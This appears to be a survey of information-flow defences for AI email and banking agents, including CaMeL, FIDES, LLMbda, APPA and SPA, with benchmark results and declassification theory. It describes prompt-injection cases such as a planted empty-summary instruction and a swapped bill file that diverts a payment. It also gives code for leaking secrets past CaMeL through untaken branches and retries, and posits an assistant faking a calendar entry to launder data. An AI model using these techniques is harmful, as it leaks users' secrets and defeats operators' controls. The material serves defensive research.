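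A high score doesn't establish harm either. If Alex asks for a note to Priya about her figures, her email should strongly influence the note, and all of that influence may be harmless. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge this and add a judge for that reason. If a system blocks messages whose scores are too high, the observer may again learn something from a message's absence, since the score depends on the secret.

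### Soft labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes building measurements of this kind into the labels. An output would carry several soft labels, each with an estimate of how much information the output contains about one labelled source. The paper also suggests removing or altering inputs and measuring the effect on the agent's actions, and studying the model's internals until researchers have a simpler algorithm that they can analyse in its place. Siddiqui and colleagues already do something close to removing inputs, and GIF is an early attempt to produce the estimates that soft labels would need.

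With soft labels, the reply to Marco might be marked as containing 0.1 bits about Priya's email, and the operator would have to decide whether 0.1 is acceptable. No measurement can settle that, because the answer depends on whether the information is about lunch plans or unpublished earnings. Small leaks also add up over many messages, so the operator would need a limit for the whole exchange as well as for each message. Hard labels avoid these decisions by treating any possible influence as full influence, which protects Priya's email but also blocks the reply to Marco.

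## Keeping secret and untrusted text out of the same model call

Alex's assistant can reply only to Alex, because a single model call has read every email in the inbox. If a separate call wrote the reply to Marco without reading Priya's figures, that reply would need no release. An operator can therefore reduce the number of releases by dividing the work between several model calls and controlling what each one reads.

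### The two-model pattern and CaMeL

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models to protect it from prompt injection. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools and can only return a value. If the stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything.

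The privileged model has to work with values that aren't in its input, so the surrounding software stores each value under a name. To show Alex a summary of the stranger's email, the privileged model requests a summary of "email 3", receives the summary's name, and issues a command to display the text stored under that name.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further. The privileged model writes the entire plan as a program before any tool has returned data. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model where the plan says so. As *SPA* describes it, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks these records before the call. If Alex asks for an answer to Marco's email, the program might look like this:

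```
mail  = read_email(from="Marco")
reply = quarantined_model("Answer this question politely", mail)
send_email(to="Marco", body=reply)
```

The quarantined model reads only Marco's email, so the permitted readers of the reply are {Alex, Marco} and the program can send it without a release. The reply can't contain the sales figures because the call that wrote it never received them. The stranger's email can't add a line to the program either, since the privileged model finished writing it before reading any mail.

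The contents of the reply are less secure than the steps the assistant planned. If Marco's email contains a planted instruction, the quarantined model may follow it when it writes the text. Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells the model to produce an empty summary. The assistant then carries out its planned steps but sends an empty message.

### How FIDES hides what it reads

CaMeL's privileged model never sees the values its program produces. FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time and sees what it can of the results. It hides only the data that would restrict the planner's context. Each round works as follows:

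1. A tool returns a result whose parts have their own labels. FIDES compares each label with the current label of the planner's context.
2. If showing a part to the planner would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores that part in a variable, together with its label. It shows the planner everything else.
3. In place of the hidden part, the planner sees a name such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can use as an argument in later calls.
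4. When the planner requests a tool call, FIDES replaces each name with the stored value and its label.
5. FIDES checks the call against the policy and either runs it or refuses.

A call and its arguments can have different labels because different steps may have produced them. A policy for sending messages might therefore require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, but accept a message body that draws on untrusted web pages. For confidentiality, the policy requires that every recipient be permitted to read what the call sends.

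In Alex's case, the planner starts with a context that anyone may read. Each of the three emails would shrink the set of readers, so FIDES stores all of them in variables. The planner then chooses which ones to pass to the quarantined model:

| What Alex asks for | What the quarantined model reads | Who may read the result | Release needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the figures to Priya | Priya's email | Alex, Priya | No |
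| Answer Marco without the figures | Marco's email | Alex, Marco | No |
| Summarise the inbox for Alex | All three emails | Alex | No |
| Tell Marco how the quarter went | Priya's and Marco's emails | Alex | Yes |

With separate calls, only the last request needs a release, and it is the one that would tell Marco something he may not know.

The planner can also read a variable's contents, but from then on the variable's label applies to the planner's context. To limit what it takes in, the planner can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and read only the answer. A FIDES policy may place fewer restrictions on that answer because it carries so little information.

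### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Whether the planner needs to open anything depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the data turns out to be. Every possible state *d* of the data has a set of action sequences that solve the task, and the task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

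```
⋂_d  (action sequences that solve the task on d)  ≠  ∅
```

The definition ignores calls to the planner's own model. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the planner can pass them on by name without reading them. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent if the quarantined model writes it. Checking the emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one is data-dependent, because the right calls depend on what the emails say.

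Suppose Alex says, "If the quarter was good, invite Marco to dinner on Friday." The planner could ask the quarantined model whether sales rose and then open the answer. That answer comes from Priya's email, so its readers are {Alex, Priya}, and once the planner has opened it, the planner's context has the same readers. By the join rule, the planner can no longer write to Marco. Marco could infer from the invitation's arrival that sales had risen, even if it contained none of Priya's email. Dividing the work differently doesn't help, because Alex has asked for something that Marco can see and that depends on the figures, so the assistant needs a release to send the invitation.

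A task can need a release even when its steps don't depend on the data. "Send Marco the growth figure" takes the same steps every quarter, but only Alex and Priya may read the message body, so sending it to Marco requires a release. Separation removes the need for a release only when the steps an observer can see and the content that reaches them are both independent of data they may not read.

A task is data-dependent if the assistant has to look at the data before deciding what to do. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo and found that 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with 44 per cent of the banking tasks and 43 per cent of those in the messaging app Slack. Many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says.

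### Explicit secrecy

FIDES does not guarantee noninterference. The property Costa and colleagues establish for confidentiality is explicit secrecy, which rules out explicit flows but not implicit ones. To test for it, take one run of the agent and treat the steps it took as a fixed procedure. Then apply this procedure to data that differs only in its secrets. The public data must come out the same both times. If *g* stands for the combined effect of the steps in a run that starts from data *d₁*, the condition is:

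```
if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data,
then g(d₁) and g(d₂) agree on all public data
```

Explicit secrecy has to hold for every partial run. A procedure that copies Priya's growth figure into a message to Marco fails, because different figures produce different messages. The dinner invitation passes, because the agent's steps after a good quarter include sending Marco a fixed text, and the same steps applied to a bad quarter send the same text. The agent would have sent nothing after a bad quarter, but explicit secrecy doesn't depend on what the agent would have done. Noninterference does, so the invitation violates it.

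Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, since it would essentially prohibit any call that might write public data after any call that might read secrets. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. Their argument is convincing for a planner that reads every result, because each of its decisions could depend on everything it has read, but less so for the plans FIDES handles best. A planner that has seen only the names of Priya's and Marco's emails can't base its next call on their contents, so a stronger guarantee seems possible for data-independent tasks.

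The formal treatment also assumes a deterministic model and leaves out timing and the size of network packets.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL tracks when a secret affects a decision, as well as when it is copied. For example, if a program sends an email only when a secret balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email because the condition depends on the balance. However, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways a secret can get past this tracking.

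The first uses a branch that the program doesn't take. Their example works like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if account.balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

For a customer above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to false and CaMeL marks it secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so CaMeL never marks `rich` secret, and it stays true and public. The last line tests this public variable and sends the email. For a customer below the threshold, `rich` becomes false and the program sends nothing. The outsider learns which customers are above the threshold, although CaMeL has labelled `rich` public in both cases. Denning described this weakness of run-time monitors in 1976, and Fenton had published an example two years earlier.

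A planner that has read only an honest request would not normally write such a program. The leak matters more if an attacker influences the planner, which is when an operator would most want the labels to hold.

The second leak is outside the interpreter. Model-written programs often fail, so CaMeL runs the interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again but doesn't track labels as the interpreter does. Suppose the policy blocks the first attempt only if the balance exceeds 500,000. Whether there is a second attempt then depends on the secret, and that attempt can test 250,000 or 750,000. Twenty attempts are enough to find any whole-number balance up to about a million. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes between attempts, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee. They regard one leaked bit per run as normal for systems of this kind, but the loop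 can repeat the leak any number of times.

### Noninterference for programs that call models

LLMbda, the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, labels every value and the conversation with the model. A program can clear the conversation or start a temporary copy of it, so a programmer can write the two-model pattern as ordinary code. The model's output takes the label of the conversation that produced it, and if the output is code, it runs under the same label. To prevent the untaken-branch leak, the interpreter stops any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

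Stopping can itself reveal something, so the theorem is termination-insensitive: it allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else. To compare random answers, Garby and colleagues represent the possible results of a program as a subdistribution, a list of probabilities that may add up to less than one. The missing part is the probability that the program never finishes. For example, the assistant's replies to Marco might look like this, with invented numbers:

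| Priya's figures | "Wait for the announcement" | "I'll get back to you" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Two subdistributions are compatible if a third one gives every result at least as much probability as either of them and still adds up to no more than one. Adding the larger number from each of the two reply columns gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the rows are compatible. The difference between them could come entirely from runs that didn't finish. If the program always finished and the rows were 0.6 and 0.4 for good figures and 0.5 and 0.5 for bad ones, the larger numbers would add up to 1.1, and the rows would be incompatible.

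The theorem states that if two inputs differ only in data the observer is not allowed to see, the observer's views of the results are compatible. It applies to every program in the language, including those that run code written by a model.

Garby and colleagues also give a limit on how far apart the two views can be. Let μ and ν be the two subdistributions, and div the probability of not finishing:

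```
½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  ½ ( div(μ) + div(ν) )
```

The left side is the statistical distance between the results, and the right side is the average probability of not finishing. In the table, the distance is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. The inequality follows from compatibility. For each result, the difference |μ − ν| equals twice the larger number minus the sum of both. The larger numbers add up to at most 1, while μ adds up to 1 − div(μ) and ν to 1 − div(ν). The differences therefore add up to at most 2 − (1 − div(μ)) − (1 − div(ν)), which is div(μ) + div(ν). Halving both sides gives the limit. If the program always finishes, the limit is zero, so the two distributions are identical.

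A failed policy check counts as not finishing, so an operator whose checks stop many runs gets a weaker guarantee. The distance also covers only the results that arrive. If the program stops after every good quarter and replies after every bad one, the distance is 0.5, but Marco can tell with certainty whether the quarter was good or bad by whether he gets a reply.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues construct the covering subdistribution directly. They define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see, and puts an empty value in its place. Three facts then complete the proof:

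- The skipping run gives each visible result at least as much probability as the real run, because a computation that it skips can no longer prevent the program from finishing.
- Two inputs that differ only in hidden data produce the same skipping run, because it never uses that data.
- The probabilities in the skipping run add up to no more than one.

The skipping run therefore covers the real runs for both inputs, which makes those runs compatible. The proof assumes that the model's answers follow a fixed probability distribution given the conversation. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean and also wrote the interpreter in it, so the theorem applies to the program that calls the model. This narrows the gap between proof and implementation that lets CaMeL's retry loop leak. However, their formal model treats all data sources as part of the program, and they list a better treatment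 of real external tools as future work.

### Testing the separation on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, such as booking hotels, sending messages and making payments. Its security tests pair each task with several attacker goals, one at a time, and put the attacker's instruction into data that a tool will return. In the commonly used "tool knowledge" attack, the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Fixed functions check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

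Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, which are now old models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Policy checks cut the share of tasks that an ordinary GPT-4o planner completed from 99 to 38 per cent in banking and from 93 to 20 per cent in Slack. With the same checks, FIDES completed 53 and 48 per cent, although the ordinary planner did better on travel. No attack that violated the policies succeeded. FIDES hid data here only because it was untrusted, never because it was secret, so the scores are weak evidence of how often separation would let Alex's assistant send a message without a release.

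#### The banking experiment

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks. Its privileged model writes a plan as code, as CaMeL's does, but first tests and fixes the plan on artificial data. Only the finished plan runs on the real account, so a retry can't carry secrets from one attempt to the next. The plan may contain endorsements, which treat particular untrusted values as trusted. The privileged model must write these into the plan before it reads any outside data, and a separate theorem shows that they can affect only integrity.

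The experiment combined 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, which gives 144 pairs, and ran each pair three times per model. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never call, so separation alone should usually stop it. The other 47 are harder, because the plan for the user's task could also carry out the attack. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals:

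| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed, under attack (%) | Harder attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 75 ± 18.9 | 65 ± 6.7 | 139 of 141 (90–99.8%) |
| LLMbda agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 75 ± 20.0 | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 ± 22.0 | 59.5 ± 6.2 | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| LLMbda agent, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 ± 24.2 | 60.2 ± 7.2 | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
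| LLMbda agent, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 ± 23.3 | 56.2 ± 6.8 | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 ± 23.4 | 71.1 ± 7.7 | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 ± 21.4 | 72.2 ± 7.4 | 138 of 141 (88.9–99.6%) |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 30 ± 8.1 | 134 of 134 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 41.5 ± 7.9 | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |

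Garby and colleagues conclude that their LLMbda agent, which always enforces its labels, completes about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its checks and about twice as many as CaMeL does with them. With only 16 tasks, the intervals are so wide that the first comparison could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points. The advantage over CaMeL with its checks is clearer under attack, where the intervals don't overlap, although some CaMeL runs didn't finish. The comparison is also uneven because the LLMbda agent enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Endorsement explains part of the agent's advantage. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks without endorsement, but still more than CaMeL with its checks.

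Both attacks that succeeded against the LLMbda agent paired the same user task with the same attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill described in it, but the attacker has replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan endorses the file's contents, so the attacker gets the money. Without endorsement, the agent blocks the attack but can't pay the real bill either. Labels mark both versions of the file as untrusted, so they can't distinguish the real bill from the attacker's request. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case when testing CaMeL and classed it as outside the attacks their system is meant to stop.

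CaMeL without its checks also failed twice on attacks that separation should have stopped. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model never read the file, but it wrote a program that looped through the file and had a command for each tool. Whoever wrote the file could therefore control the tools as if the privileged model had read it.

These experiments mainly test integrity. Endorsement in LLMbda doesn't release secrets, so the number of tasks it recovers doesn't measure how many would require releasing private data.

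New models have also made AgentDojo less useful as a security test. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, report that GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, followed none of the injected instructions in 160 runs of the office tasks, or in 60 further runs with five families of attack. Any defence tested on such a model would show zero successful attacks, though the benchmark can still measure how many tasks the defence prevents the agent from completing.

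### Recovering from a blocked call

Even with separate calls, an agent often has to read something that restricts its context, and the restriction affects the rest of a long job. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more can never unblock a release, because it can only shrink the set of permitted readers and lower the level of trust.

Their system, APPA, therefore responds to a blocked call with a search for permitted ways around the problem. Apart from simply accepting a restriction, it has four kinds of step to work with:

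- The agent completes a missing prerequisite, such as logging a clearance before emailing contract terms to a client.
- An authority approves that exact call. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another model.
- A registered transformation produces a version of the data with a less restrictive label, for example by removing personal details, or supplies a label for data that had none.
- The agent reads the restricting data in a separate branch, so the main context keeps its label.

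A prerequisite helps only when the policy demands one, and a branch must be created before the main context reads the data. If a message to Marco already contains Priya's figures, APPA can send it only with an approval or a registered transformation. The search finds an exception if the rules contain one, but the people who registered the rules must have decided beforehand what each authority may approve and what each transformation may change.

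APPA also checks how a call will change the label before running it. One tool in the tests reads a confidential financial document and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single call. A monitor that checked only the label's value before the call would allow the call and detect the problem only after the email was sent.

A branch starts with a copy of the main conversation and its label. In one test scenario, the agent must review an employee's confidential file, log the review, and tell the whole company that it is complete. If the main agent read the file, it could no longer write to everyone. With APPA, a branch reads the file and logs the review, and the main agent sends the notice. A branch can also return a value in a fixed form, such as a number or one of a few categories. The form limits how much the branch can reveal, but it doesn't guarantee that the value is true or can be made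 public. An operator has to decide what label the returned value should have.

Branches also share a record of completed actions, which creates an implicit flow. If the branch logs the review only when the file contains no problem, and the company-wide notice depends on the log, everyone who receives the notice can learn that there was no problem. Kravchenko and colleagues do not claim to prevent this. They say they guarantee that releases are authorised and recorded, but not general noninterference.

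They tested APPA on two benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The first, Bench-Corp, consists of 20 company scenarios that they designed to require recovery. APPA completed 87 to 91 per cent of the runs, depending on the model and the prompt, and none of the attacks succeeded in 600 runs. With enforcement turned off, the agent completed 88 to 93 per cent, but attacks succeeded in 30 to 38 per cent of the runs. With Luna, removing branches reduced completed runs from 88 to 56.5 per cent, and removing the suggested ways around a block reduced them to 35 per cent, so many of the completed runs depended on these recovery steps. All the attacks still failed in both cases.

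The second benchmark, AgentThreatBench, comes from other researchers, and protection lowered the completion rate more than on the first. None of the attacks succeeded in 720 runs, but APPA completed 64 to 77 per cent of the runs, compared with 83 to 98 per cent for an unprotected agent. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, which rejects correct answers that lack an exact phrase.

Kravchenko and colleagues also compared APPA with two configurations of FIDES. On Bench-Corp, the FIDES configurations completed 36 to 46 per cent of the runs and let attacks succeed in 26 to 35 per cent. However, their policies didn't contain the rules that the scenarios test, such as who may receive a document and what has to happen first. The results therefore reflect incomplete policies more than a weakness in hiding data.

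### Memory across queries

An assistant that stores earlier work can bring secret and untrusted text back together days later. In an example from *SPA*, an agent on Monday reads an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the stored invoice enters the planner's context, an instruction hidden in it can change the plan. Even if the planner never reads the invoice, a correct plan can send the money to the attacker's account.

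SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. When the next query arrives, the planner sees only the description, which gives the value's format, what it represents and which query produced it. An earlier planner wrote most of this description before any tool ran, so the stored value couldn't influence that part. If the new plan uses the result, the system retrieves the value with its original label during execution.

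Suppose Alex has the assistant read Priya's preview on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to update Marco on the quarter. The planner can see that it has stored sales figures, but not what they are. If its plan puts the figures in a message to Marco, the system retrieves them with their label, {Alex, Priya}, and rejects the plan.

The system runs this check before it runs the plan. The planner writes one complete plan per query in a small language with six kinds of step, and the system checks both branches of every condition under the label of the data that the condition tests. The check therefore covers assignments in untaken branches, which escape the check in CaMeL. If a plan fails, the query ends and the planner can't revise the plan, so repeated attempts can't leak information through the checker's refusals.

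Flow control greatly reduces the share of tasks the agent completes. The researchers turned AgentDojo's tasks into conversations of two to five queries and tested SPA on them with GPT-5.4-nano as the agent's model. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 62.5 per cent of the conversations without flow control and 35.3 per cent with it. The check rejected about 45 per cent of the runs with flow control. On the original single-query tasks, the completion rate fell from 53 to 29 per cent. Attacks rarely succeeded in any version. In conversations, their success rate was 0.3 per cent without flow control and 0.2 per cent with it. The researchers acknowledge that the attack hardly tests instructions that lie dormant in memory.

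Hiding stored values from the planner had a much smaller effect than the check. When a later query needed a result that an earlier one had stored, the later plan retrieved it 95 per cent of the time without flow control and 90 per cent with it. Showing the planner the values raised the share of completed conversations only from 62.5 to 65.9 per cent. Most of the loss came from ordinary tasks that use outside data in an action requiring trusted input, such as paying the amount on an invoice. SPA cannot make exceptions for these tasks, but the SPA paper suggests adding an explicit check that would raise the trust level of a particular value.

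## Stating what may be released, by whom, where and when

Some requests need a release even after an operator has separated the model calls. If Alex wants the assistant to tell Marco how the quarter went, the reply has to depend on Priya's figures, which Marco may not read, so somebody has to write down an exception. Researchers have proposed many ways to state exceptions for ordinary programs. Some control only the route by which a secret reaches the outsider, and others control what the outsider learns.

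### A named route

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) starts from a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages enter on the "red" side in plain text. Their bodies go through an encryption unit, while their headers, which network switches have to read, go through a bypass. The "black" side recombines the two and sends them out. The policy allows information to pass from red to black only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

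Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy. Forbidding red to interfere with black blocks all traffic, while allowing it also lets red send plain text directly. Rushby therefore uses an intransitive relation, in which red may affect the encryption unit and the encryption unit may affect black, but red may not affect black directly. He describes the same arrangement for military secrets, which can move from a higher level to a lower one only through a "downgrader".

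The definition changes what the purge deletes. Goguen and Meseguer's version deletes every command from users who must not affect the observer. Rushby, following earlier work by Haigh and Young, keeps a secret command if a permitted chain of later commands connects it to the observer. Writing ipurge for this gentler deletion, the condition in the earlier notation is:

```
see(u, w) = see(u, ipurge(w, u))
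```

Suppose Priya's mail may reach Marco only through a release gate, and the following happens in order:

1. Priya sends the sales figures.
2. The gate sends Marco a message.
3. Priya sends a correction.

The ipurge for Marco deletes the correction, because the gate did nothing after it arrived, so Marco must see the same thing whether or not Priya sent it. But the ipurge keeps the original figures, because the gate acted after receiving them, and the definition sets no limit on what Marco learns about them. A gate that forwards Priya's email word for word satisfies the policy, and so does one that tells Marco to wait. The ipurge also keeps everything else that reached the gate before step 2, including a message from last month about a colleague's illness.

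Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem. Showing that nothing reaches Marco except through the gate is still useful, because the operator then has only the gate to examine. But if the gate is a language model that has read the whole mailbox, the operator still has to work out what that model might release, which was the original problem.

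### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sorted the existing definitions by the aspect of a release that each one controls:

| Dimension | Example in an ordinary program | Example for Alex's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What | A shop may log four digits of a card number | Marco may learn whether Alex is free on Tuesday |
| Who | Only the owner of the data may release it | Only Alex may decide to tell Marco |
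| Where | Only the downgrader may pass secrets to a lower level | Only the calendar tool may answer questions about free time |
| When | A buyer gets the software key after paying | Marco may have the figures after the company publishes them |

A rule that covers one dimension can fail on another. If a shop may release any four digits of a card number, an attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase and collect the whole number. The rule limits what each purchase reveals but not who chooses the digits. The "who" dimension also covers whether someone who plants text in the mailbox can influence a release.

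Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "how" and "why" as dimensions. They left out "how" because they thought the other dimensions already covered it, and "why" because the reasons for a release depend on the application and designers settle them before anyone writes code. That is less true of an assistant, which composes each message when the occasion arises, so nobody settled the reason for that message at the design stage.

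They also propose four principles as sanity checks for any definition of a secure release:

- **Semantic consistency.** Replacing code that releases nothing with equivalent code does not change the verdict. For example, a program stays secure if `x + 1` becomes `1 + x`.
- **Conservativity.** A program without releases is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Copying a salary into a public variable with no release statement is therefore insecure.
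- **Monotonicity of release.** Adding a release to a secure program cannot make it insecure. Marking the constant 0 as released, for instance, should do no harm.
- **Non-occlusion.** A release cannot hide another leak. Permission to publish the average salary does not excuse printing every salary on the next line.

Reasonable definitions can fail these checks. One version of intransitive noninterference for programs fails monotonicity because it assumes that the observer notices when a release statement runs, even one that releases nothing. Sabelfeld and Sands treat a failure as a sign of a possible weakness that needs explaining, and don't require every policy to satisfy all four checks.

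They also construct a naive rule to show why non-occlusion matters. Under this rule, two runs must look the same to the observer unless at least one of them executes a release. The rule passes the first three checks, but an assistant that followed it could get permission to release one date and then send Marco the entire mailbox.

### Delimited release

In 2003, Sabelfeld and Myers published a definition that controls what a program releases. The programmer marks certain expressions over secret data as escape hatches, whose values may become known. Let *M₁* and *M₂* be two possible memories before the program starts. With one secret level and one public level, a program satisfies delimited release if this holds for every such pair:

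```
if    M₁ and M₂ agree on all public data,
and   eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every escape hatch eᵢ,
then  the observer sees the same result from M₁ and from M₂
```

As with Smith's definition of noninterference, the comparison applies only when both runs finish. If there are no escape hatches, the second line disappears and the definition becomes noninterference. The definition allows a difference between two runs only if the value of at least one escape hatch also differs between them.

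For the three employees who earn 40, 50 and 60 thousand, the escape hatch is the average, (*s₁* + *s₂* + *s₃*)/3. If the first and third employees swap salaries, the average is still 50, so the published result must stay the same. The honest program passes this test because it publishes only the average. The following program contains the same release statement but launders the first employee's salary through it:

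```
s2 = s1
s3 = s1
publish(release((s1 + s2 + s3) / 3))
```

When the salaries start as 40, 50 and 60, the program publishes 40. When they start as 60, 50 and 40, it publishes 60. The original salaries average 50 in both cases, so delimited release requires identical results and rejects the program. Someone who looked only at the last line would have approved it. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that intransitive noninterference doesn't directly prevent this attack, because the salary goes through the official release.

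Their second attack repeats a small release. A shop may learn whether a customer's electronic wallet holds enough for one purchase. The attacking program tests whether the wallet holds at least 8, subtracts 8 if it does, and then does the same with 4, 2 and 1. For a wallet that holds 11, the results are yes, no, yes and yes, so the program can recover the balance by adding 8 + 2 + 1. Delimited release rejects this program too, because the declared escape hatch covers only a single comparison with the original balance.

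Sabelfeld and Myers enforce the definition with the usual checks for explicit and implicit flows and a rule that a program may not change a variable before releasing an expression that uses it. The released value then equals the escape hatch's value at the start, so two runs whose escape hatches start with equal values release equal values. The rule is stricter than necessary, because it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the result, although this reveals less than releasing the number itself.

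An assistant can launder information through a calendar in the same way. Suppose it may tell Marco whether Alex is free on Tuesday. If sales fell, it adds a false appointment on Tuesday and then reports that Alex is busy, as the calendar now shows. Two mailboxes with the same calendar but different sales figures produce different answers, so the assistant violates delimited release. It could avoid this by answering from a copy of the calendar made before it read anything else. However, the definition covers one run at a time. If the assistant added the false appointment yesterday, today's run starts with it in the calendar and satisfies the definition. An operator would have to treat the two sessions as one run to catch the leak.

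#### What an escape hatch permits

Delimited release lets a program release every declared hatch, so it cannot express a rule such as "one of these two secrets, but not both". It can express some conditions, because a hatch may combine secret and public data. For example, a hatch might return the sales figures if the company has published them, and nothing otherwise.

The definition also collects escape hatches from the whole program, including parts that never run. A release statement in an unreachable branch can therefore cause a leak elsewhere to count as permitted, which is why Sabelfeld and Sands mark delimited release as failing non-occlusion. Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* combines control over what a program releases with control over where the release happens.

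People can also easily permit more than they intend. A hatch only determines which secrets must remain indistinguishable. Sabelfeld and Sands show that if a function gives a different result for every input, declaring its result as a hatch also lets the program release the input itself. For example, if no two passwords have the same hash, a program that may release the hash may also print the password. Similarly, if an operator lets the assistant send Marco a French translation of Priya's email, and different emails always have different translations, delimited release would also allow it to send the original.

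### "Is Alex free on Tuesday?" and "a helpful reply"

An operator can write the rule for Tuesday without having seen the calendar and without running a model:

```
free(Tuesday) = no appointment overlaps working hours on Tuesday
```

To test the assistant, the operator compares two calendars that differ only in whether Alex sees a dentist or a lawyer on Tuesday. The hatch is false for both, so Marco must receive the same reply. The reply "Alex is busy on Tuesday" passes if the assistant sends it in both cases, while "Alex has a medical appointment" fails. If a third calendar has nothing on Tuesday, the reply may change, because the operator has decided to release that difference.

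Marco can also supply the day as a public input, but then he can ask about every day in turn and work out when Alex is free. Sabelfeld and Sands similarly point out that a function that tests whether a secret equals a chosen value can reveal the whole secret if it is called enough times. The hatch defines only the content of one answer, so the operator needs another rule for how many answers Marco may get.

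"A helpful reply to Marco" is different. To test it, the operator would have to calculate its value for two mailboxes and compare them, and nobody has defined a function that does this. The assistant itself supplies one. Let *A(p, s)* be the text that it sends when the public data is *p* and the secrets are *s*. Here *p* includes Marco's question and, for simplicity, the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. If the operator names *A* as the escape hatch, delimited release requires:

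```
if    A(p, s₁) = A(p, s₂)      (the escape hatches agree)
then  A(p, s₁) = A(p, s₂)      (Marco sees the same reply)
```

Every function satisfies this condition, including an assistant that tells Marco to wait and one that pastes Priya's whole email into the reply. Delimited release requires that a program reveal no more than the operator has declared releasable, and here the operator has declared everything the program might write.

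Describing helpfulness more precisely doesn't solve the problem as long as the model's output remains the hatch. The argument doesn't depend on any property of *A*, so it applies equally to a well-trained model and a malicious one. Retraining the model also changes the policy, and the new model automatically satisfies the new policy. Treating the random numbers as hidden doesn't solve the problem either, because the hatch is then the probability distribution over replies, and the condition reduces to the tautology that equal distributions are equal.

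Delimited release could still reject a leak outside the reply. If the assistant sends Marco the same text after good and bad quarters but searches the web for different phrases, the search company sees a difference that the hatch does not cover. If the operator names every output as a hatch, delimited release no longer rejects even this leak.

### Narrower functions and fixed answers

One way to avoid the problem is to name a function that someone can define without referring to the model's reply. Suppose Alex is willing to tell Marco whether sales rose, but nothing else about the quarter. The hatch *e(s)* is then a yes or a no, which ordinary software can calculate from the figures. A separate model call *B* can still write the message if it reads only that value and the public data:

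```
reply = B(p, e(s))

if e(s₁) = e(s₂), then B(p, e(s₁)) = B(p, e(s₂))
```

Delimited release holds here for any model *B*, and this time it limits what Marco can learn. He may learn the direction of sales but not the size of the change, because the call that writes to him never receives the size. A bad model could still write him something rude or false.

The weakness is that someone has to foresee the question. If Marco asks whether the Paris office did well, the operator needs another function. The choice between functions must also depend only on Marco's question, because a choice the model makes after reading the figures can reveal something about them. Wording can also make an open-ended function look narrow. "What Marco needs to know about the quarter" sounds more limited than "a helpful reply", but if a model reads the mailbox and decides what that is, its output is another *A*.

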